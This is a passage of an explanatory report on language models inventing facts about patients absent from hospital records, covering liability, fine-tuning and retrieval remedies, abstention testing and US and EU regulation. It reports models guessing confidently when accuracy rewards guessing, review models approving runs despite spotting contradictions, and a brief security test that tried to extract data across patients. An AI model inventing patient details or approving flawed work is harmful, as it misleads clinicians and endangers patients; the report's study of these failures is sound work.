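*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, in a decision that doesn't bind other courts. The court reasoned that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given the chatbot's warnings and the journalist's own doubts, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss.

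This reasoning would apply poorly in a hospital, where a signed medical record carries no warning that its contents may be made up and readers have good reason to believe it. A false statement about drug use could damage a patient's reputation. But many legal systems protect honest communication between professionals who need the information, so a patient such as Green might do better with a data protection complaint than with a defamation claim.

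Negligence is the more natural claim when a patient is injured. The patient must usually show that the professional or hospital owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and thereby caused the injury. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells the public that staff must check notes before adding them to a record and are responsible for their accuracy. A doctor who signed Keller's note unread would therefore find it hard to blame the software. According to *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)*, legal responsibility for a copied error lies with the person who copies it, so the claim could extend to whoever wrote the discharge letter.

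Patients would often struggle to prove harm. The London patient had a false record and an obvious failure of review, but he suffered little more than an evening of worry. Keller's lawyers would have to show that penicillin would have worked better and that the surgeon withheld it because of the false entry. If the hospital had kept neither the draft nor the audio, the lawyers might be unable to show how the allergy got into her record.

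Making the signer responsible gives hospitals and software companies a simple answer to who is accountable for errors, and it gives staff a reason to read carefully. But it does not make staff good at catching plausible errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools write in their notes despite a lack of training and guidance. A court could also ask whether a hospital was negligent in relying on staff review that it had reason to know would often fail.

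## Which training and design choices reduce invention?

Staff reviewers miss some invented details, so it matters how many a system produces. Developers can try to reduce factual forgetting, invention about unseen people, or unsupported additions to a supplied record, but a method that helps with one may not help with the others. Most of the training methods that researchers have tested address forgetting. For an unseen person like Maria Keller, the most dependable protection is a system in which software looks her up in a database before the model writes anything and replies "no record" if it finds no match.

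### Stopping early, filtering and "I don't know"

The easiest remedy for forgetting is to stop training early. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the training data avoided most of the damage, because the model had learned few unknown facts by then. They warn that this may work less well when a model trains on many tasks that peak at different times. Early stopping also doesn't teach a model to decline questions, and the model in the experiment still answered every test question and got 57% of them wrong.

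Filtering out facts the model doesn't know helped when training ran long, preventing most of the forgetting. But developers can filter too strictly. A copy of the model trained only on facts it had always got right scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for a copy trained on facts it had sometimes got right.

A pretrained model presumably knows almost nothing about a hospital's private patients, so a filter would remove nearly every closed-book question about them. It could keep examples that include the patient's record in the prompt, because the model can read the facts there. The experiment with cleaned doctors' summaries suggested that answers that go beyond the record teach a model to add details, so these examples need their own filter. *Stick to What You Know* cites similar research by Thulke and colleagues, in which removing training examples that strayed from the retrieved text made a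 model more faithful to it.

Relabelling keeps the unknown examples but changes their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the whole test right.

| Share of all test questions | Original answers | Unknown facts relabelled |
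|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 41.3% |

For every 100 questions, relabelling reduced the number of right answers by 6.7 and wrong answers by 34.6. If a right answer earns one point, relabelling raises the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.19 points (6.7 ÷ 34.6). A false diagnosis in a patient's notes surely warrants a larger penalty than that.

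Relabelling reduces both forgetting and unfounded answers. After long training, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while accuracy fell to 38.8% for the model trained on the original answers. The test covered public facts and a single model, so it is only indirect evidence about unseen patients. Kang and colleagues' results with "I don't know" answers also support relabelling.

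A hospital that relabelled every patient fact would get a model that abstains about all of its patients, which is fine if the facts come from a database. Training a model to recall 10,000 real patients and abstain about everyone else would be much harder, because the model would have to tell the two groups apart by name. Suslov's classifier was right only about two-thirds of the time on a similar task.

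### Protecting old facts during training

Kaplan and colleagues tested two changes to the training procedure instead of the data. In the simpler one, they updated only the attention layers and froze most of the model, including the feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of the facts.

The other is self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

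L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θ_i)

where θ stands for the current weights and θ_i for the teacher's. L_task is the usual prediction loss, and λ, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Here p_teacher and p_student are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree. The temperature τ, set to 0.5, makes both sets of probabilities more concentrated before the comparison.

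Suppose, with made-up numbers and ignoring the temperature, that the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1 for some city. If the model being trained shifts to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.04. If it shifts to 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. The penalty therefore allows small adjustments but discourages large changes in what the model would answer. The software computes it on the new training examples, so it needs no old text, unlike the penalty that Marek and colleagues used.

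| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without unknown facts | None included | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut forgetting from about 15 percentage points to about 2, measured from the early peak of about 93%. It also worked in two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves reduced forgetting much less. LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes with fewer computing resources by training small add-on matrices, also did much less and kept at most 83.4% of the old facts.

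Attention-only training also reduced forgetting, but mainly because the model learned almost none of the new facts. The paper's figures contradict a statement in one appendix that training all the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting. On ordinary instructions, a judge model preferred the attention-only model's replies to reference replies 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 52.3% for self-distillation. The test had only 200 instructions, so these gaps are uncertain, but a hospital that wants a model to use its house style might lose a little of that style by training only the attention weights.

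Neither method was shown to make a model abstain when asked about people who were not in its training data. Kaplan and colleagues' tests measured how much knowledge the model lost, so they could not detect an invented diagnosis for Keller. There are reasons to expect that neither method would help much. In self-distillation, the penalty keeps the model close to a teacher trained on questions that all have definite answers. The attention-only model correctly answered only 1% of the unknown questions in its own training set, and it presumably answered most of the others wrongly instead of abstaining. A model trained this way on closed-book patient questions might therefore invent details even about patients in its training data.

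### Training only on what the model can recall

Real training answers mix facts the model learned in pretraining with facts it didn't. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning rewrites the answers so that they contain only facts learned in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know*, published in August 2026, compares several ways of doing this on the same 3,468 general instructions.

The strictest method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims. For every factual claim, a second model writes five questions, and the pretrained model answers each one twice. The claim stays if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to at most two contradict it. The second model then rewrites the original answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

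The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did when asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the pretrained model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Written by the pretrained model, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
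| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 but also halved the supported ones. Removing low-confidence claims cut unsupported claims by about a third and kept almost all the supported ones. But it didn't make the model refuse more often, so it had no visible benefit for questions about people the model had little information about.

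In a follow-up experiment more directly relevant to hospitals, the researchers kept 302 refusals in every training set and varied the facts in the other 1,777 answers. When those answers contained only facts the model could recall, it declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half the facts were unknown to it, and 4 when all of them were. This suggests that adding a few hundred "no record" examples to a hospital's training set may achieve little if the rest of the set states facts about patients that the model didn't know.

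The test closest to asking about an unseen patient used questions about plausible concepts that don't exist. After Recall Rewrite, the model refused 66.3% of these, up from 43.9% with the original answers. Judging from the published scores, it also refused about 27% of the answerable questions, up from 12%. Even with the best method here, the model still answered about a third of the questions about made-up concepts, and an ordinary name like Maria Keller is a weaker cue to refuse than an invented word.

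### Looking the patient up first

A hospital can avoid relying on the model to detect when it lacks a fact. It can fine-tune the model for task and format, where small training sets bring large gains, and keep patient facts in its database. When a clinician asks about a patient named Keller, software searches the patient register for her name and date of birth. If it finds one match, it adds that patient's record to the prompt. If it finds several, it asks for another identifier. If it finds none, it returns "no record found" without running the model.

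This addresses invention about unseen people directly, because the abstention comes from ordinary software and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The order of the steps matters when the model operates the database. In a sample task from *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated hospital record system for testing such models, the model has to find the record number of a patient with a given name and date of birth. *GRASP* (2026) includes a rule for tasks that supply the record number. The model must search for that number, wait for the result, and use the returned identifier in every later request. Without the rule, models sometimes requested data before the search had finished, or sent a placeholder such as "Patient/UNKNOWN".

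As a different safeguard, Duke University's health system runs its Scout assistant inside one patient's open chart, so the clinician has already chosen the patient. Scout links each claim to its source and, during the period studied, kept no memory between tasks. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that security testers tried and failed to extract data across patients. The testers also found that an early stand-alone version relied on the main record system to control who could see which patient and had no check of its own. The developers fixed this before the wider release.

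Evidence from real records is encouraging but limited. Yeh and colleagues summarise an earlier randomised trial in which a manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabricated content. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, assuming the claims were independent. Scout has since completed more than 80,000 tasks, but the institute that built it ran the study of that period, which measured use rather than accuracy. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a Tokyo hospital's record database for six infection-control tasks, and the model consistently chose and ran the correct search tools.

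Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and reported that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%, compared with 15–25% for specialised training. These figures are a weak basis for ranking the two. The studies defined hallucination differently, so the reviewers did not pool them. Retrieval also typically meant fetching guidelines or journal articles, which could not show whether Keller has diabetes.

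### The wrong patient

A system that retrieves patient records can retrieve the wrong patient's. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted 60 wrong-patient errors into otherwise correct runs on MedAgentBench. Half of the errors left the final answer unchanged, so a clinician reading only the answer could not have noticed them. A simple rule that compared the patient identifier in each request with the one in the task caught all 60.

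Such a rule can't help when the clinician has opened the wrong chart or somebody has filed another patient's letter in Keller's record. It would also miss mix-ups in systems that deliberately fetch other patients' records. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a chest X-ray with reports on three similar X-rays from other people. This raised the model's score for identifying findings from 0.20 to 0.40. But 76% of its reports contained a finding that appeared in the other people's reports and not in the patient's own. Chance overlap would explain only 18%.

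The model also copied phrases about other patients' bodies and devices, such as "right breast is absent". Choosing only the most similar X-rays would not have solved this, because the error rate was just as high among the closest matches. The study tested an older general model on 100 X-rays, and newer models may copy less. Even so, hospitals have good reason not to use real patients' letters as examples of their house style in a prompt.

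### The missing document

Retrieval can also find the right patient and miss the relevant document. In one example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a model was asked when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 that day. It searched under a standard code, but the database used a local one, so the model replied that no result existed. The record contained a rate of 21 at 2 a.m. In another, the software allowed the model only one search, which it used to find the right hospital visit. It couldn't then look up the procedures linked to that visit, so it failed to confirm one that had taken place.

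A false "nothing found" can be as dangerous as an invented detail. If a search misses a patient's penicillin allergy, the doctor may prescribe penicillin. Software should therefore show "no record" only when it can't match the patient to a record. When a search within a record finds nothing, it should show a different message, such as "not found in the documents searched".

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* that omissions will become a bigger problem than hallucinations. A reader can check an invented statement by following its link to the source, but has no link to follow for a fact that was left out. All eight clinicians interviewed so far in a study by Roberts raised hallucinations as a concern, and none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. The argument is plausible, but Roberts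 and colleagues know of no large study of harm from omissions, so it is too early to say which error matters more.

Cost can make omissions more likely. In 2026, Scout's developers replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. Searches of the whole history had cost a median of $1.51 each, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. A two-year search could miss an operation from five years ago unless a note from the past two years mentions it.

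Retrieving more text does not fully solve the problem either. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that retrieval was the first bottleneck, but that more evidence did not guarantee more reliable responses. Its improvements to retrieval also helped less when a model already did well without retrieval. This difference should be smaller for private records, since a better general model still lacks the facts about what happened to Keller.

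### Details the record doesn't contain

Once the right documents are in the prompt, the remaining faults are misreadings and unsupported additions. The test on Finnish breast cancer records isolates this stage fairly well because the models did not have to fetch documents. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* reports that an automated grader marked 78 of the best model's 1,664 free-text answers as wrong, an accuracy of 95.3%. In 38 cases, rewording a question without changing its meaning turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Summaries leave more room for error than short answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites research that found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low.

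One remedy is to check each claim in a generated summary against the patient's record before anyone reads it. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) pairs a specialised Llama model, which writes the summary, with a separate checker that contains no language model. The checker tests negations, numbers and the order of events.

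Such checks are less reliable for facts than for identity. Ghafouri also planted 60 errors in which the model misreported a value from the record. A rule-based checker caught 70%, and a majority vote of six language models caught 35%. Some of the six detected the contradiction but still approved the run. The reviewing models did much better when they were given the record than when they were given only the tested model's actions, so a second model is of little use as a reviewer without the source text.

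Fine-tuning can help here too, if the training examples include questions whose answers aren't in the record, paired with replies that say so. This is an inference from the experiments on "I don't know" answers, which did not use patient records.

### The case for storing personal facts in the weights

Kaplan and colleagues argue that many realistic uses require a model to learn new facts, and they propose self-distillation to do this without losing old ones. *Stick to What You Know* takes nearly the opposite view, that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge and that retrieval or further pretraining works better. Both papers discuss facts in general, but nobody appears to have published a defence of storing patients' private facts in a model's weights.

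The need to work without a network connection, for example in an ambulance, is rarely a reason to train a model on patients' files, because a device that can hold a language model can almost always hold a small database as well. A database also lets its operators check who is requesting a record and correct one entry without changing the others. Judging by Suslov's experiment, most patients' files may contain too little repetition for a model to learn them reliably.

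The case for training facts into a model is stronger when they are not confidential, rarely change and appear in many documents. The clinic director's name, which the Erlangen model learned, is one example, and the details of a fictional patient in a teaching simulator might be another. If the director leaves, the model will give the wrong name until the hospital retrains it or puts the new name in the prompt.

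## How should a model be tested on people it has never seen?

A hospital that trains its model to reply "no record found", or adds a database lookup, still has to test whether the change works. The most direct test is to ask about people known to be absent from the training data and count how often the model answers anyway. Nobody seems to have done this with patient files, but most of the methods for it exist in other research.

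*It's All Training* (2026) offers the closest template. It describes small language models trained only on text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so the researchers knew which subjects the training data covered. They asked "What do you know about...?" for 500 covered subjects and 600 others. Their largest model abstained on 20% of the covered subjects and 67% of the others. OLMoE, a comparable model trained on web text, abstained on 1% and 7%.

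Much of the difference probably comes from training, since a fifth of the main question-and-answer examples taught the first model to decline, hedge or correct the question. Despite its low rate, OLMoE wasn't inventing everything. About 81% of its checkable claims about the 600 subjects were right, and it had probably read about many of those subjects on the web. Only about a quarter of the subjects were people, all of them notable enough for a Wikipedia article.

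### Choosing the people

The steps below adapt published methods. Their combination, and the details specific to patients, are a proposal that nobody has tested.

1. Before training, pick several hundred patients at random and remove every document about them. Zucchet and colleagues did the equivalent with artificial people. Splitting the data by document or by question is not enough, because another letter about the same patient could stay in the training set.
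2. Search the remaining training text for the names of the withheld patients. When the researchers behind *It's All Training* did this for their 600 outside subjects, they found 298 of the titles somewhere in the text. A withheld patient's name might similarly turn up in a relative's notes.
3. Add a similar number of made-up people. Lu and colleagues built names from fixed lists of first names and surnames, then searched Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata for real namesakes. They found no match for the subjects of 2,995 of their 3,000 questions. A hospital should also search its own patient register, and draw names in roughly the proportions found there.
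4. Match both groups to patients in the training data. *It's All Training* matched subjects by type and by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. For patients, sensible substitutes would be age, sex, length of file and how common the name is.
5. Put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same instructions and settings.
6. Label every reply, and report the results for each group separately.

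The withheld patients have real files, so testers can check how often an invented answer happens to be right. Made-up people have no file anywhere, and a hospital can create thousands of them without giving up any training data. Testing on patients who first arrive after training also leaves the training data intact, but they may differ from earlier patients, for example if the hospital has opened a new ward.

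Step 5 shows what fine-tuning changed. If the original model declined 280 of 300 questions about withheld patients and the fine-tuned model declined 40, fine-tuning likely caused the drop. If the original model already answered nearly all of them, the problem existed before the hospital fine-tuned the model.

### What to count

| Reply | Person in the training data | Unseen person |
|---|---|---|
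| Definite answer that matches the file | Correct answer | Invention that is right by luck |
| Definite answer that doesn't match | Wrong answer | Invention |
| "No record found" | Unnecessary abstention | Correct abstention |

*Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, has a workable rule for labelling replies to questions about health records. A reply counts as declining if it states that no records exist or that the information is unavailable. It counts as an answer if it gives any concrete value, such as a date or a drug name, even a wrong one. Lu and colleagues also count a hedged guess as an answer, which seems right because "possibly diabetes" can still end up in a patient's notes.

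Testers should label each reply as a whole, for example as an abstention, before checking its individual facts. In *It's All Training*, replies that amounted to abstentions still contained checkable claims, many of them about the model's own knowledge. Counting those claims would have raised the main model's share of supported claims about outside subjects from 62% to 77%.

The test should also compare how often the model refuses questions about unseen people and about people in its training data. A model that replies "I can't discuss patients" to every question would score perfectly on unseen people, but the comparison would show that it refuses for everyone. Refusing questions about people in the training data is a fault only if the model is meant to answer from its weights.

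### Scoring with a stated penalty

Accuracy rewards guessing, but a test can remove that incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the penalty should therefore be

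L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, for a wrong answer. In the earlier made-up example, the model assigned a probability of 0.85 to Maria Keller's supposed diabetes. Even if that probability were accurate, answering would lose half a point on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 9).

The next table compares two imaginary models on 100 people in the training data and 100 unseen people, with one question each.

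| | Guessing model | Abstaining model |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data: right, wrong, abstained | 80, 20, 0 | 72, 2, 26 |
| Unseen: right by luck, wrong, abstained | 30, 70, 0 | 1, 3, 96 |
| Accuracy on all 200 questions | 55% | 36.5% |
| Score with a 9-point penalty | −1,000 | +18 |

The guessing model has the higher accuracy. It invented a diagnosis for all 100 strangers, and the 30 that happened to be right raised its accuracy. The penalised score counts these lucky guesses as wrong. Counting them as right would change the scores to −700 and +28, but the same model would still be ahead on this score.

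Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, stating the scoring rule in each question. Without the two-answer safeguard, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The researchers also found that accuracy can understate how many questions a cautious model could answer correctly. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini under ordinary instructions, but when both were told to make their best guess, it scored 21.8% against o4-mini's 20.2%.

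The *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition on medical records whose main score deducts 10 points for a wrong answer or any attempt at an unanswerable question, and awards a point for correctly abstaining. By that rule, the abstaining model in the table would score 108, but a program that declined every question would score 100. Any such score should come with the score for always declining.

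The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A hospital might want a confidence threshold of 0.99 for allergies, which means a penalty of 99 points. No level of confidence justifies an answer about a person the model has never seen, so evaluators should report the plain invention rate next to the score.

### How many people to test

If a model's true invention rate is p, the chance that it invents nothing in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would give this result at least 5% of the time is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

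| Trials with no inventions | Upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single invention in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the hospital would then need roughly 475 trials in total, with no second invention, to bring it back to 1%. The bound also applies to the mix of questions as a whole, not to each kind of question. If the 300 trials cover six kinds equally, each kind has only 50 trials and a bound of 6%. This matters because models invent answers to some kinds of question much more often than others.

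Even a 1% invention rate can produce dozens of invented answers a year. If staff ask 1,000 questions a day and 2% of them concern someone with no record, the model would receive 7,300 such questions a year and invent answers to 73 of them. At a rate of 0.1%, it would invent about seven. These workload figures are assumptions, and a hospital should substitute its own.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that when a drug study reports no adverse events, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. This also applies to studies of models.

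### Ways the test can mislead

#### Familiar names

A person who is absent from the hospital's files may still have a name that is common on the web. Lu and colleagues, for example, made up a person called Emily Brown, a name that many real people surely share. Few outsiders can search a commercial model's pretraining data for such a name. Familiarity seems to affect how often a model abstains. The main model in *It's All Training* abstained on 74% of outside subjects whose titles never occurred in its training text, but on only 59% of those whose titles did. A hospital should therefore report results for common and rare names separately. It should also avoid testing only on unusual names, which would probably make the model look more cautious than it is.

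#### Questions that assume a record

The question "What was Maria Keller's diagnosis at her last admission?" implies that she was admitted, while "Do you have a record of Maria Keller?" does not and may be easier to answer correctly. Clinicians will mostly ask the first kind of question, so the main test should use it, with the neutral wording as a comparison. The model should also be tested with the same instructions it has in the product. Telling it to admit when it doesn't know can eliminate nearly all made-up answers, so test results would be misleading if the product lacked that instruction.

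#### Automated judges

A person can read 300 short replies, but a hospital may want another language model to label 3,000, and this judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the inventions it is meant to count. Suppose 1% of replies are inventions and the rest are proper abstentions. If the judge catches 95% of the inventions but wrongly flags 2% of the abstentions, the measured rate will be about 2.9%.

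Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the judge's errors with the kind of formula that Liao and colleagues applied to BioMistral. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a sample that people also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the sample's limited size. Lu and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on all 200 replies, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

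The judge may also make different errors on different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming by default that one set of error rates applies to every model. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, so people should label samples from both the original and the fine-tuned version. It would also be sensible to have someone read every reply the judge flags.

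#### Several questions about one person

If a model that invents one detail about a person tends to invent the rest, asking ten questions about each of 30 people is closer to 30 independent trials than to 300. If the test finds no inventions, the upper bound on the invention rate is then about 10%. *It's All Training* accounts for this by resampling whole subjects, not single facts, when it calculates confidence intervals. That method doesn't work when the test finds no inventions, because every resample also contains none. A simpler way to avoid the problem is to ask only one question about each person.

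#### Updates

A result applies only to the version of the system tested, so the hospital should repeat the test after further fine-tuning, a change to the instructions or an update from the supplier. It will also need new names if it has since trained the model on the old ones, either as "no record" examples or by including the withheld patients' files. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* makes a similar point about published tests, which go out of date as models change and developers optimise for them.

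### What existing benchmarks cover

Tests of medical knowledge reveal little about this problem. The models in that red-teaming study had a median accuracy above 80% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, yet hallucinated on most of the study's deliberately difficult prompts.

Abstention benchmarks, which test whether a model declines to answer when it should, are closer to the test needed here. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories, including false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. No category covers named people missing from the training data. The models abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, the medical dataset, and larger models were hardly better overall. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average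 in the two models that were compared with their originals. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the automated judge was only 88% accurate, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, turned medical exam questions into an abstention test called MedAbstain. They removed key facts from some questions and gave others an option to abstain. Offering the option generally made models more uncertain than removing the facts did. This suggests that a hospital should give its model an explicit "no record" reply as an option, though the patients in the exam questions are fictional and described in the prompt.

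Other benchmarks use questions about hospital databases. *M3* (2025), a system that lets a chat model query clinical data, correctly abstained on 69 of 100 unanswerable questions from the EHRSQL competition (95% confidence interval 59% to 77%). In some failures, it ran a valid query but presented the result as something else. *SCARE* (2025) has three kinds of unanswerable question: small talk, requests beyond what a database query can do, and questions about a type of data the database doesn't hold. None of these covers questions about absent patients, but they would be easy to add by using patient numbers that aren't in the database.

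| Test | Includes unseen people? | What is missing for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *AbstentionBench* | Not as a category | Named private individuals |
| MedAbstain | No | Questions about people's records |
| *SCARE* | No | Absent patients |
| SyntHal | Yes, made-up | Medical facts, fine-tuning on records |
| *It's All Training* | Yes, real and notable | Private individuals, medical records |
| Suslov's experiment | Yes, made-up | Medical records, a published invention rate |

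Suslov's experiment may be the quickest way to get a first estimate, because someone would only need to count how many of the model's replies about the people left out of training gave a definite answer.

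## What do regulators and health bodies require before and after deployment?

Regulators wrote most of their rules on medical AI for companies that sell products, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own staff often falls partly outside them. None of the main frameworks appears to require testing a model on unseen people. England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to covering the Maria Keller case, because its safety standards apply to organisations that use the software as well as those that make it.

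### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The current version is dated 29 January 2026.

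Exempt software must meet four conditions. It cannot analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional check the basis of each recommendation. Software for patients or for urgent decisions does not qualify, but the FDA lists preparing discharge papers and other patient summaries among the functions that can qualify.

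The last condition matters most for invented details. A closed-book assistant would seem to fail it, because a diagnosis produced from the model's weights has no source to check. An assistant that links each statement to a note could pass. The guidance also recommends that software tell the user when expected input is missing, which is close to recommending a "no record found" message. Applying the guidance to Keller's case is an inference, since none of the four conditions mentions invented content.

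The regulatory status of many note-writing tools is unclear. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, if it meets the other conditions and a professional finalises the result. But the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out that the guidance does not address the broader range of documentation tools. The status of hospital-made models is also unclear. The exemption depends on the software's purpose, not who built it, but the agency's reviews centre on companies bringing products to market.

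The FDA has no specific rules yet for devices that generate text. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper sets no policy and is not draft guidance. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

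The paper suggests judging a device by how independently it acts and how much its output matters clinically. It also raises the idea of a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, which would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In a passage quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA reasons that such a device can receive and produce so many different texts that the usual method, testing a representative sample, may not be feasible. This is a fair point about open-ended conversation, but it is less persuasive for questions about unseen people, because a few thousand of them are enough to measure how often a model answers when it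 should decline.

Fine-tuned models also change after approval. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative AI-enabled devices can also change through their prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails, which a plan limited to retraining would not cover.

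A company that builds on someone else's model may know little about how that model was made. The discussion paper raises the idea of a voluntary master file, which the model's developer could use to give the FDA confidential information. The device company would still have to show that its own product is safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

### European Union

Two European laws can apply to the same medical tool. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a review by an independent organisation called a notified body. The AI Act classes most AI devices that need such a review as "high-risk" and adds duties, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not mention hallucination.

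The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect many public hospitals.

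After manufacturers complained of overlapping rules, lawmakers removed machinery from the EU AI Act's high-risk regime. They kept medical devices in that regime, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The European Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act fits with product law. It must also adopt legal acts specifying which overlapping duties may be limited, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

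Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation partly exempts hospitals that make their own devices. A hospital can make and use a device without review by a notified body if, among other things, it has a quality management system, documents the design, reviews experience from use and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The AI Act's high-risk class for devices depends on outside review, so a model that meets these conditions may also fall outside that class. This follows from the wording of the two laws, but a regulator could read them differently.

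Fine-tuning will rarely make a hospital responsible for the underlying model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a hospital becomes responsible when its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The Erlangen team's fine-tuning, for example, took far less.

### Britain

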